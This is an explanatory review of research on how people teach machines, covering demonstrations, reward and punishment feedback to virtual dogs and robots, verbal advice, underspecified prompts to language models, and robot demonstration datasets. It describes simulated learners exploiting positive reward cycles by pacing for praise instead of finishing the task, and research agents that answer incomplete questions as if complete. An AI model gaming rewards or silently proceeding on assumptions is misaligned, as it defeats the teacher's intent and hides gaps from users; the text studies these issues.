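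People can sometimes tell that a movement is meant to communicate without being told. *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication* models an observer who checks whether any goal in the surroundings could explain a person's path. Zigzagging towards an object is inefficient, but it still gets the person there. People saw paths as more communicative when they more quickly ruled out all such goals. A program that did something similar might recognise a teacher's loop as a message, though it could also mistake a lost person for a teacher.

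### Teaching on request in a small world

The doing group, which made few detours, is the better guide to what people do when nobody asks them to teach. The showing group was explicitly told to inform a partner and expected to earn more if the partner did well. These experiments therefore show that people can demonstrate more informatively, but not that they do so whenever a machine is learning from them. Because the instructions and the bonus came together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

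The people demonstrating in the coloured-tile game had an unusually good idea of what the learner might think. They had already learned all eight possible sets of rewards by trial and error, and they knew that the learner was unsure only whether each of three colours was safe or dangerous. The teachers in Aboody's experiment with the light-up machine had no such list of possibilities.

Ho and colleagues mainly compared people showing a task with people just doing it, so their results don't establish how close people came to the best possible demonstration. In the map study by Cakmak and Lopes, most people without guidance missed the best routes for teaching. Participants could teach only by choosing where to start, because the program then drew the best route for the task and they could not add a detour.

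In one of the map tasks, crossing dark ground used ten times as much battery power as crossing light ground. The best demonstration started where a short dark route and a long light route were almost equally good, but none of the ten unguided teachers found it. After their demonstrations, an average of 54% of the possible rewards still fitted what the program had seen, compared with 0.06% after the best demonstration. People can teach better than they would by simply doing a task and still leave the learner with most of its uncertainty.

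Physical tasks also make it harder for the teacher to attend to everything the learner needs to know. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone guiding a robot arm that is carrying a cup of coffee. The person concentrates so much on keeping the cup upright that its distance from a laptop varies, and the robot cannot tell whether that distance matters.

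## Training a virtual dog with rewards and punishments

A teacher who demonstrates a task decides what the learner will see, while one who uses rewards and punishments has to wait for the learner to do something and then respond, often with little more than a yes or a no. How much the learner gains from this depends on how it interprets a reward.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) compares two ways a dog might learn from a biscuit it gets for walking towards the house. It may want more biscuits and do whatever brings them, or it may take the biscuit as a message that walking towards the house was right. If the task is to press a lever once, both kinds of dog will press it. But in a task with several steps, the same biscuits can teach one kind of dog and mislead the other, so the rewards people choose are evidence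 of which kind of learner they expect.

### Biscuits as prizes and as messages

The experiments took place in a virtual garden of three by three tiles. The dog started in the bottom left corner and had to reach the house in the top right by following a path up the left side and along the top. It had to avoid the other four tiles, which were garden, so the right route was up, up, right, right.

One kind of learner maximises reward. It rates each step by

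value of a step = feedback for that step + γ × the most it can earn afterwards

Here γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. At γ = 0.9, a biscuit on the next step is worth 90% of a biscuit now.

The other kind of learner treats feedback as a message about the teacher's target policy, the rule for which way to go from each tile. There are 2,592 possible policies in this garden, and the learner compares them using Bayes' rule:

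P(policy | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | policy) × P(policy)

The dog's learning algorithm assumes that the teacher tends to reward steps that fit the target policy and punish steps that don't. In the version that people later trained, praise counts as 0.5 and multiplies the odds that a step was right by about 2.7, while a biscuit counts as 1 and multiplies them by about 7.4. From the starting tile, the dog can go only up or right. If all policies are considered equally likely at first, one biscuit for going up raises the estimated probability that up is correct from 50% to 88%. More biscuits would raise it further, but the algorithm gives the dog no reason to go back for them.

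### How praise can keep a dog out of the house

Suppose the owner gives praise worth 0.5 for each step towards the house and a biscuit worth 1 for going in, and does nothing when the dog steps back. The dog earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5 by taking the direct route.

After three steps, the dog is next to the door. If it goes in, it gets the biscuit and the lesson ends. If it steps back, it gets nothing, but it can then step forward to the door again for another 0.5. This is a positive reward cycle, a series of steps that returns the learner to where it was with a net gain. At γ = 0.9, walking back and forth forever is worth 0.45 / (1 − 0.81), or about 2.4. That is more than twice the value of the biscuit, so a dog that maximises reward will never go in.

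A time limit doesn't solve the problem. If the lesson lasts ten steps and later rewards count in full, the dog earns the most by stepping back and forward three times and entering the house on the last step. That earns 4 points instead of 2.5.

The owner could stop praising the steps along the way and reward only going in, or could punish each step back. In this example, any punishment greater than 0.26 makes going in at once the better choice for the dog. A dog that treats feedback as a message needs neither change, and praise along the way helps it learn which direction is right from each tile.

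A cycle through the garden can also give the dog a net reward, even if the teacher punishes every mistake. For example, the steps up, up, right, down, down, left take the dog back to the start. If a teacher gives +1 for each correct step and −1 for each wrong one, the dog gets two punishments for its steps in the garden, three rewards on the path and a fourth reward for leaving the garden, for a total of +2.

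### Feedback for single steps

In the first experiment, Ho and colleagues asked 40 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a "school" of 24 dogs, and analysed data from 39 of them. Each dog took one step, and together the dogs covered every possible step in the garden. People responded on a slider that ran from an uncomfortable electric shock (−1), through scolding, doing nothing and praise, to a few treats (+1).

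The researchers checked five possible cycles, and 36 of the 39 people gave feedback that contained at least one. Walking back and forth on the path counted as a cycle if both steps earned a reward. For loops through the garden, one biscuit might not make up for one shock, so the researchers asked each person whether a dog would prefer various sequences of feedback to no feedback. For example, 25 people thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by two praises. A loop through the garden counted only if the person's answers implied that a dog would like it. On the numerical scale, the six-step loop earned an average of +1.20.

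People mostly used one of two styles. Fifteen rewarded steps along the correct route to the house and punished others. Another 16 based their feedback on where the dog was allowed to be. They rewarded it for stepping onto any path tile, even when it was walking away from the house, so it could earn a reward on every step by pacing back and forth. Most of these 16 had mentioned the goal of reaching the house when they described the task, so they had apparently understood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have wanted to teach the dog to stay on the path first, or assumed that it could already tell the path from the garden.

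This second style helps a learner that uses feedback to work out where it may walk. But it can mislead a learner that takes every reward to mean it moved in the right direction, or one that tries to collect rewards.

Perhaps people meant praise as a message and biscuits as a reward. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with 80 people. Half could use only physical feedback (a shock, a tap, a rub or a biscuit) and half could use only scolding and praise. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people limited to physical feedback and 35 of the 40 limited to scolding and praise.

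None of these dogs could exploit the rewards, because each took only one step. A second pair of experiments used one scripted dog that improved over several "game days" and finally walked the six-step loop. After two perfect days, 37 people gave the loop an average of +0.67. After seven perfect days, another 41 people gave it +0.19, which was not clearly different from zero. They still rewarded correct steps, but less than before. This second average is weak evidence against the idea that people use rewards as prizes, although a teacher who wanted to remove the positive cycle could have done so much earlier.

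### Training a dog that exploits the rewards

In the last three experiments, the learners responded to the feedback. Each experiment had 180 participants, who each trained one learner for ten game days. A day ended after ten steps or when the learner reached its goal. Participants were told that their bonus would depend on how well the learner later performed on its own.

Two of the six learners treated feedback as a message. The other four maximised reward, either by planning with a map of the garden or by trial and error, and started with neutral or optimistic expectations about untried steps. In the first experiment, the dogs took a random step 20% of the time to explore. In the second, they always took the step they rated best. The third experiment replaced the dog with Alex, a four-year-old boy who had to reach the bathroom by walking on the wooden floor instead of the white carpet.

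Ho and colleagues first used simulated teachers to check that the task was possible. One gave a large reward for reaching the house along the path, and punished the dog for entering the garden or walking backwards. This worked for all six learners. Another also rewarded steps along the path, which worked mainly for the learners that treated feedback as a message.

The human teachers got similar results to the second simulated teacher. They taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but only the learners that treated feedback as a message consistently learned to finish the task. The others often collected rewards on the path instead of entering the house. People were least successful overall with learners that planned ahead, because these were better at finding the loops that earned rewards. Some trial-and-error learners did reach the house, which Ho and colleagues attribute to their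 not finding the larger rewards available elsewhere.

People could have broken the cycles by giving smaller rewards for the steps along the way, but they barely adapted. These rewards fell by only about 0.01 to 0.03 per day, from roughly 0.6 or 0.7, and they fell no faster for learners that were exploiting them. In the first experiment, people even gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead than to those that learned by trial and error. With Alex, the feedback people gave did not clearly differ between learners.

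Participants may not have had enough time in ten short days to work out what was wrong, and nobody explained to them how the learners worked. The experiments therefore show what people do without guidance, but they don't show whether a short explanation would have helped. Expertise may not be enough to prevent these mistakes, since Ho and colleagues note that people who understand reinforcement learning also commonly create positive reward cycles by accident.

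The participants also thought of the learner as a dog or a child, though they knew it was virtual. Real dogs and children usually learn from praise. Ho and colleagues think this is probably because dogs and children can also interpret praise as a message. Another possible reason is that they have wishes of their own. A real dog may get tired of pacing or want to go inside, whereas the virtual dogs had no goal other than positive feedback.

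*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Allen, whose mentor praises him for writing short, clear sentences. If Allen wrote this way only to earn praise, he would have no reason to continue once his mentor stopped reading his work, but he can keep using the lesson if he treats the praise as a message about what good writing is. People who reward each good step may be relying on the learner to treat praise this way.

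A designer can also avoid the cycles by making the learner consider only the immediate feedback for each action. The dog then can't step back to earn praise on the next step. But Ho and colleagues point out that such a learner can't use feedback to plan for later actions.

### Rewards for what should happen next

People training a robot may want to reward things it hasn't done yet. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006), 18 people taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could send a reward or punishment at any time, and could click on an object to attach the message to it. The instructions described these messages as feedback, and the learning program treated them all as rewards for the latest state of the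 kitchen.

Many players instead used object rewards as advice. Eight of the 18 gave most of their object rewards to something other than the object Sophie had last used. In the clearest cases, 15 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Leaving the object there achieved nothing, so the reward could only mean that Sophie should pick it up.

A program that takes this advice as feedback wrongly learns that an empty bowl on a shelf is good. A learner with a separate channel for advice could use the advice to decide what to try next. In another paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified Sophie to accept guidance. A second group of users then taught it significantly better on several measures.

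People also gave much more reward than punishment, with 69.8% of their messages positive on average. Most players already favoured rewards in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing well, so the robot's progress doesn't explain the imbalance. Some said they expected the robot to learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that punishment may also have seemed useless because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to it. They planned to give the robot an "undo" response, such as putting down an object it had just picked up, to make the effect of punishment visible.

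Unlike the dog trainers, these players changed their approach when it didn't seem to work. Many tried object rewards but stopped once they noticed that clicking on an object made no difference. They also gave more feedback over the first three quarters of training, apparently because they saw that it was helping. A learner that responds visibly may therefore get better teaching. But people can only correct a misunderstanding if they notice it, and it may have been easier to tell from Sophie's behaviour that object rewards did nothing than to recognise a positive reward cycle from the dog's pacing.

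All but one of the players taught Sophie the task, even though Sophie maximised reward. A program can sometimes learn even when it doesn't use people's feedback the way they meant it. These players could train for as long as they liked. Sophie was also more short-sighted than the learner in the pacing dog example, with a γ of 0.75. At that value, pacing would be worth only about 0.86, so the dog would go into the house for its biscuit.

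### Praise for improvement

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people give different feedback on the same action depending on what the learner usually does. They told participants that a virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at reaching a goal. Bad dogs walked straight through forbidden tiles, alright dogs took a long way round, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

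Each participant watched the dog behave as described for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, so everyone saw the same first step. The researchers compared the feedback people gave for that step. If people had judged only the step itself, the three groups should have given similar feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback resembles the advantage of an action, which is how much better the action is than what the learner would otherwise do. Suppose the bad route is worth 0, the alright route 5 and the good route 8. The table compares the resulting advantages with the feedback people gave, which could range from −50 to 50.

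| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the alright route in this example | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +5 | +9.8 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 |
| Good | −3 | −10.8 |

People rewarded the dog's step when it was an improvement and punished it otherwise. Advantage alone doesn't explain why they punished a dog that kept behaving as before. Its advantage was zero, yet people punished it at least as much as a dog that had got worse. They may also have been comparing its behaviour with the good route they wanted it to learn. The participants had unusually clear information about the dog's previous behaviour, because the researchers described it and showed them examples.

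The researchers built an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for feedback that measures advantage. In its basic form, it changes the learner's policy after each action by

change in policy = learning rate × feedback × direction that makes the action more likely

The last term also corrects for how often the learner already chooses the action. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged. A teacher can therefore praise a new skill, stop once the learner has mastered it, and concentrate on something else. Basic COACH doesn't add up expected future praise, so praising it for stepping forward doesn't encourage it to step back and earn the praise again.

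An earlier algorithm called TAMER works badly when a teacher gradually gives less praise. It treats each piece of feedback as an example of a fixed score for that action, and chooses the action with the highest score. Suppose a robot has learned a score of 4 for staying still and 2 for moving forward. If the teacher then gives a reward of only 1 for staying still, that action's score moves down towards 1. Once it falls below 2, the robot moves forward, even though the teacher has just rewarded it for staying still. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect on a real robot. With COACH, even a small reward made the robot more likely to stay still.

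The researchers also used COACH to train a small wheeled robot with a camera to perform five behaviours involving a ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but failed at the two that combined several skills. To teach one of those two with COACH, the trainer used a method from animal training. The trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then rewarded the whole sequence. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and knew how to give the kind of feedback COACH needs, so the trial doesn't show how well other people would do.

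To give feedback based on an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the learner would otherwise do, a teacher must know the learner's current behavior. Ordinary teachers can only estimate this by watching, but they seem to do it fairly well, at least in a small garden. In Ho and colleagues' experiments with the improving dog, participants' ratings of its ability correlated at about 0.95 with its true ability, although their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were less accurate. People may make the same kind of judgment when they compare two attempts, considering how good the decisions were rather than how much reward each attempt collected.

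*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from the raw pixels of the video game Minecraft. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH could end up with a poor policy whether feedback was based on the target policy, reward or advantage. They proved that a modified version converges under all three, which makes it safer when nobody knows which kind of feedback a person will give.

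### What silence means

Teachers don't always react, and their silence can be informative. A dog trainer who gives treats for good behaviour and ignores mistakes in effect punishes the dog by withholding a treat. If a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog is doing well.

*Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) studied this with a virtual dog that had to chase away rats. A rat approached from one of the four sides of the screen, and the dog ran towards one side. Suppose the dog chooses a side at random, with a 25% chance of being right, and the teacher gives no reward or punishment. By Bayes' rule, the dog should draw very different conclusions depending on how the teacher usually gives feedback.

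| Teacher's habit | Silent after a right move | Silent after a wrong move | Chance that the move was right, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards right moves | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| Usually reacts to both | 10% | 10% | 25% |
| Mostly punishes wrong moves | 90% | 10% | 75% |

In two studies with volunteers, 125 training sessions fitted the first habit, 93 the second and six the third. In the remaining three, the teachers rarely reacted to anything. Most of these teachers were therefore more likely to stay silent after a mistake than after a correct action.

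The paid participants, recruited through Mechanical Turk, taught differently from the volunteers. When the learner looked like a dog, they reacted to both right and wrong moves in 151 of 178 sessions and mostly rewarded right moves in 25. Loftin and colleagues had expected people to punish a dog less than a robot, a snake or an arrow, but the share of teachers who mainly gave rewards was 14% for the dog and between 9% and 12% for the others. Some of the volunteers came from online dog-training communities, where people may be used to withholding treats, while the paid participants could earn a bonus for training the learner well. Either difference might help explain the contrast between the two groups.

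Since teachers use silence differently, a program with a fixed interpretation of it will misinterpret some of them. The researchers' first algorithm, SABL, must be given the teacher's habit in advance. The second, I-SABL, infers it. If clear feedback has already shown which way to run when a rat comes from the left, I-SABL can check whether the teacher was usually silent after correct or incorrect moves in that situation, then interpret silence the same way in other situations. In the user studies, these algorithms learned from less feedback than algorithms that treated feedback as numbers to maximise.

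However, people may also fall silent because the learner has improved. The trainers of the improving dog rewarded correct steps less as it mastered the route. A learner that had inferred that silence means "wrong" could then start to doubt what it had just learned. COACH would avoid this mistake, because silence leaves its policy unchanged, but it would also learn nothing when a teacher withholds a treat to mark an error. To learn from both kinds of teacher, a learner would have to allow for habits that change during a lesson, which I-SABL's model of the teacher does not do.

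### What people would do if they could choose

All these experiments limited how people could respond, so people may have used rewards partly because they had no better option. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, asked people how they would help a robot if they could do anything. The 34 participants watched six videos of a cleaning robot learning to get around a room and a robot arm learning to push a box of medicine across a table. The videos showed early, middle and late stages of learning, and after each one participants described in their own words how they would help.

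Hilpert and colleagues sorted the 204 answers using four headings, whose initials form the name of their TOSS framework:

- **Triggers** are what prompted the person to help, such as a repeated failure, a single odd movement or a sign of progress.
- **Objectives** are what the person wanted to change, which could be how the robot moved, what it achieved or what it knew.
- **Signals** include praise and criticism, corrections, demonstrations and information, as well as deliberately doing nothing.
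- **Strategies** range from coaching the robot to rebuilding it, changing the task or leaving it to learn alone.

A learner that accepts only rewards can't use many of these ideas. One person wanted fewer vases in the room, and others suggested a sensor for detecting large objects or a map of the dirt and furniture. Someone who wants to give such a learner a map might try to convey the same information by rewarding each permitted tile, like the dog trainers who marked permitted places.

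Hilpert and colleagues argue that experiments with live learners hide people's natural approach, because teachers have to compensate for the robot's flaws. This fits Sophie's players, who stopped using the object rewards, better than it fits the dog trainers, who kept giving feedback that wasn't working. But nobody in the 2026 study taught a robot, so the participants didn't have to carry out their suggestions or find out whether they worked. The question also invited them to think of other ways to help. Their answers are evidence of what people would like to convey to a learner, but experiments with live learners are better evidence of how well people convey it.

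## Teaching a learner in words

Words let a teacher talk about things the learner has not done or seen yet, such as a poisonous mushroom in the next wood. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of message that a mushroom guide might give. An instruction, such as "take the solid green one", names an action and so conveys part of a policy. A description, such as "green is worth 2", gives the value of a feature, which conveys part of the reward and leaves the choice to the learner.

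### Instructions and descriptions

In the task, a mushroom's value is the sum of its colour and texture values. Green is worth 2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth 1, solid 0 and striped −1. The three colours and three textures make nine kinds of mushroom. Each patch contains three different kinds, and the learner picks one.

Suppose the first patch has a solid green mushroom (worth 2), a striped green one (1) and a spotted red one (1). A learner told to take the solid green one earns 2, while a learner told that green is worth 2 has no reason to prefer either green mushroom, so it earns 1.5 on average. No other true description of a single feature would do better here.

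The description is more useful in later patches. Only a third of all possible patches contain a solid green mushroom, and in the others a literal learner with no other information picks at random. It averages 0.5 per patch overall. But 64 of the 84 possible patches contain at least one green mushroom, so the learner that knows green is good averages 1.29.

Sumers and colleagues call the number of choices the learner will make the horizon, H. A helpful teacher values a message by

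value of message = (1/H) × reward from this choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from a future choice

The table applies this formula to the example.

| Choices the learner will make | "Take the solid green one" | "Green is worth 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.39 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 1.34 |
| Very many | 0.50 | 1.29 |

The description is already better if the learner will make two choices.

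With a long horizon, the best message may be unrelated to the current choice. In one of the researchers' simulations, the best mushroom was a spotted red one. With a short horizon, the simulated teacher pointed the learner to that mushroom. With a longer horizon, it warned against blue mushrooms, and with an even longer one, it described green mushrooms, although the patch had no green mushrooms. Larger patches favour instructions, because a single feature is less likely to pick out the best mushroom.

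### Advice for mushroom pickers

Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people as guides to advise tourists, and analysed the messages of the 99 who passed their checks. Each of the 99 advised 28 tourists, which gave 2,772 messages. The guide could see the patch each tourist was about to pick from, and some tourists would then visit one or three unknown patches alone. The guides chose an instruction or a description from menus and never found out how the tourists did.

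People mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to tourists visiting two or four. The shift toward descriptions was large from one patch to two, but much smaller from two to four (p = 0.04). More than 90 of the 99 people used both kinds of message.

People can therefore adjust what they say to how independently the learner will act. But the experimenters made the difference unusually clear by labelling the two options "instructing" and "teaching" and explaining that a tourist who couldn't find the mushroom named in an instruction would pick at random. This amounts to brief teaching guidance, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would make the same adjustment without it.

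The researchers then tested how much a learner gains by considering why the guide chose a message. A literal learner told to take the solid green mushroom learns only what to do when it sees another one. A pragmatic learner can also infer that solid is worth more than striped, because the guide chose the solid green mushroom over a striped green one. How much more it should infer depends on whether the guide was thinking beyond this patch. The learner can estimate this from the type of message, since an instruction suggests that the guide wasn't thinking far ahead.

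| How the learner interpreted people's messages | Average reward per future choice |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assuming a horizon of 1 | 0.83 |
| Assuming a horizon of 4 | 0.91 |
| Knowing the true horizon | 0.93 |
| Inferring the horizon | 0.94 |

Inferring the horizon gained about a fifth over literal interpretation, but after one message the learner was still well short of the 1.75 that a learner that knew every value would average. The advice also helped a learner that then learned from experience. Over 25 choices, it fell short of the best possible total by 12.14 points without advice, by 10.23 when it took the advice literally and by 9.55 when it inferred the horizon.

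The pragmatic learner's whole gain over the literal one came from instructions, which were worth 0.42 more to it per future choice. Descriptions were worth 0.07 less. In the model, a teacher who cares only about the learner's reward will exaggerate, for example by saying that spotted is worth 2 when it is worth 1. The pragmatic learner corrected for such exaggeration, but people almost always told the truth. A learner that interpreted instructions pragmatically and descriptions literally would have averaged about 0.97.

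People's honesty may partly reflect how the researchers selected them. As part of the checks, people had to choose a value for each of eight messages, and the researchers excluded anyone who chose the true value fewer than seven times.

### Comments in people's own words

In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020), Sumers, Ho and colleagues let teachers type whatever they liked. In each of 104 pairs, one person had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes without knowing their values. The other, the teacher, could see the values and commented afterwards. Each pair played ten rounds.

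Teachers praised or criticised the learner in 63% of rounds, described features in 34% ("I think Yellow is bad") and named a better action in only 6% ("Top left would have been better"). They mostly began with descriptions and gave more praise as the learner improved.

The researchers built a program to infer the values from such comments. For each comment, it estimates how positive the teacher is being and which features the comment is about. "Good job" counts in favour of everything the robot has just collected, while a comment about pink squares counts only for those. If a teacher writes "pink circles" without saying whether they are good, a pragmatic version of the program treats the comment as praise. This version also lowers its estimates for features the teacher doesn't mention.

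Another 148 people then taught the programs live. The literal program averaged 34.7% of the highest possible score, the pragmatic one 42.8% and the earlier human learners 44.3%. The human learners had an advantage because they could also see their scores.

When the pragmatic program learned from only one kind of comment, it scored 58.2% with descriptions, 50.4% with praise and criticism, and 31.7% with suggested actions. Descriptions were therefore the most informative, but people gave them in only about a third of rounds. This may not be poor teaching, because people gave descriptions mainly at the start, when the learner knew least, and a learner that already collects the right shapes needs them less.

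### Telling and showing

*Show or tell?* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) compared words with demonstrations in a similar game. Objects differed in colour, shape and whether they were filled, and each was worth 1 or −1. After each of the learner's turns, teachers either sent a message or played the level themselves while the learner watched.

In the first experiment, with 208 pairs, messages roughly doubled the odds that a learner could later tell whether an object was good or bad. The advantage was larger for more complex rules. A teacher can write that filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes are good, but a learner who sees someone collect a few of each has to work out the rule, and often settles on a simpler one. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern among programs that learned to teach each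 other, except that demonstrations worked better on easy tasks.

The second experiment, with 284 pairs, tested whether words helped because they could refer to features. Some teachers could see where the good objects were but not their colours, shapes or fills. Learners learned much less from these teachers' messages, but as much as before from demonstrations.

Three quarters of the 1,430 demonstrations in the second experiment simply earned the highest possible score. The teachers knew a learner was watching, yet most did what a literal teacher would do. With the harder rule, the teachers found the task easy, but their learners found it hard.

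Teachers who write have to decide what the learner needs to know, and they can get this wrong too. In an earlier study, *Show or Tell?* (2020), many teachers who could send messages named the most valuable objects right away but said only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

### What people leave out of prompts

People who write prompts for language models also leave things out. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which people had to convey a complete instruction through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

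In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI agent that searches the literature and writes reports. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 cases (87%), the last version contained information that the first lacked. The first version lacked a limit such as a period or place in 45% of these cases, a technical term in 37%, and a preference about the answer in 33%. The study left out questions that nobody reworded, so the 87% figure may not hold for all questions. The researchers may also have learned some of the missing terms from the first answer.

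Leaving a requirement out of a prompt is sensible if the model would meet it anyway. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often models do this. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and tested three models with prompts that stated only some of the requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, but only 22.9% for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning travellers about the weather.

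Models also miss more requirements when a prompt states all of them. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met 98.7% of requirements given one at a time. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met 85.0% and Llama 3.3 met 79.7%. When Yang and colleagues had a program choose which requirements to state, Llama 3.3 met more of them with prompts that were over 40% shorter. A good teacher would therefore state only the requirements that the model doesn't meet by default.

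Developers seem to be bad at choosing which requirements to state in a prompt. The models met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts even when the prompt left them out, a higher share than for requirements in general. The developers had apparently put much of their effort into requirements the models were already likely to meet. However, they may have written those prompts for weaker models, and stating a requirement that a model already meets can still be useful. After a model update, compliance with a requirement was almost twice as likely to fall by more than 20% if the prompt had not stated it. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably meet more unstated requirements.

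A person can also leave something out because it seems too obvious to mention. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes this as a general problem in conversation, where speakers overestimate how obvious their intentions are. The confident teachers of the light-up machine made a similar mistake with human learners.

### Whether failures help people improve

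A model's wrong answer can show people that their prompt is missing something. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. The students saw several inputs with the correct outputs and wrote a description of the program they wanted. An early code-writing model, which could not see the examples, then wrote the program.

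In one task, the program had to add sales tax to a grocery bill. For one shopping list, the exact total was 15.4401, but the correct output was 15.44. One student's first prompt described the calculation correctly but didn't mention rounding, so the program failed. The student noticed the difference, asked for two decimal places and succeeded. Most students solved this task in two attempts, but three never did.

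Across the tasks, prompts that lacked needed information almost always failed, while replacing students' informal terms with technical ones rarely helped. Students who got stuck typically made trivial wording changes instead of adding information. They could see that the program had failed but had to work out which fact the model lacked.

People find this even harder when they have no correct answers to compare with. He, Naphade and Huang (2025), in *Prompting in the Dark*, asked 20 people to write and revise instructions for a model that labelled the sentiment of tweets. After at least four revisions, only nine had improved its accuracy. The researchers measured accuracy against labels that each person assigned by hand at the end. Any shift in people's standards during the session should therefore have favoured their later prompts, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

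Some revisions make no difference. In *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (2025), four people using an ordinary prompt editor revised their instructions without changing the model's output on any of 20 test questions. Vague requests can also fail. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) tested scripted 12-turn conversations and found that repeatedly asking a model to "improve" its work often stopped helping or made the work worse, while specific requests reliably changed what they were meant to change.

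Practice with feedback on what is missing works better. Ma, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *What Should We Engineer in Prompts?*, randomly assigned 30 novices to two kinds of training. Half watched a prompting tutorial and practised with ChatGPT. The others practised listing requirements, while a tutoring program asked about those they had missed, such as what should appear above a game board. Before and after the training, everyone wrote prompts to reproduce a game and a chatbot from examples.

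The first group's scores rose by 0.7 percentage points, while the second group's rose from 21.9% to 40.9%. The first group had seen the results of their prompts throughout practice, so seeing failures was apparently not enough to improve their scores much. After training, people in the second group left out fewer requirements (3.2 each, down from 5.6) but made slightly more errors in the ones they stated. A stronger model, o3-mini, followed the stated requirements more closely, but people still needed to state them.

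The learner could instead ask for what it lacks. Wen and colleagues tested whether AI systems do this by removing details from benchmark questions and giving the incomplete questions to three research agents, one of which used GPT-5.4. Missing limits and vague terms made the reports much less useful, while missing preferences usually mattered less. The citations remained about as accurate as before, so a user would have had little sign that anything was wrong. The agents mostly answered as if the question were complete. When they recognised a gap, they usually stated an assumption and carried on rather than asking the user.

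## Demonstrations and written examples in training datasets

In Ho and colleagues' grid worlds, people took different routes when they had to show a task to a partner than when they only had to do it. Operators who record demonstrations for robot datasets know that a machine will learn from the recordings. But they often follow rules about how to perform the task, and a research team or a program makes many of the choices a teacher would otherwise make.

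### What operators are told

Operators usually record a demonstration by steering a robot remotely while a computer stores the camera images and the movements. For *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), 50 people in North America, Asia and Europe collected 76,000 successful demonstrations this way in a year. The operators chose cluttered scenes with several interesting tasks and entered every task they could think of into a program, which picked one at random for each demonstration so that easy tasks and nearby objects would not be overrepresented. The program also periodically prompted operators to change the lighting, move a camera, or add or remove objects.

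All 50 operators are among the paper's authors, so they probably knew more about robot learning than most people who train robots. Even so, the team selected tasks at random.

*BusyBox* is a smaller dataset from Microsoft, with 1,993 demonstrations of a robot working the switches, sliders, wires and knob on a plastic box. *Benchmarking Affordance Generalization with BusyBox* (Fortier, Adamson and colleagues, 2026) lists the operators' rules. Most demonstrations had to take no more than 20 seconds. Operators had to move efficiently, avoid standing still and stop as soon as the task was done. They followed a script to set up the box each time, because the researchers did not want to rely on them to vary the starting positions.

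Another rule required operators to keep the relevant parts of the box in view of both of the robot's wrist cameras. Someone who only wanted to flip a switch would have little reason to do this, but it helps a learner that depends on those cameras. The demonstrations therefore suit the learner in some ways, but they aren't evidence that operators would have thought of this themselves. The operators' efficiency also doesn't show that they ignored the learner, since the researchers had asked them to work efficiently.

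For a program that copies actions, efficient demonstrations may also be good teaching, since it would copy any detours too.

Some teams also train their operators. *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024) gave operators written protocols and had researchers review five to ten test recordings before the rest of the data was collected. For a few tasks, such as handling a messy shirt, operators also received a short lesson in the best strategy.

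*AgiBot World Colosseo* (2025) describes a much larger operation, with 100 robots and more than a million demonstrations. The team tried out each task and set standards for skilled operators to follow, and annotators checked every recording. The team also trained robots on small batches of data to see what they learned. These robots paused for a long time before moving, which the team connected with idle time in the demonstrations. The operators presumably hadn't meant to teach these pauses, but the robots had copied them. The team revised the instructions and cut the idle frames.

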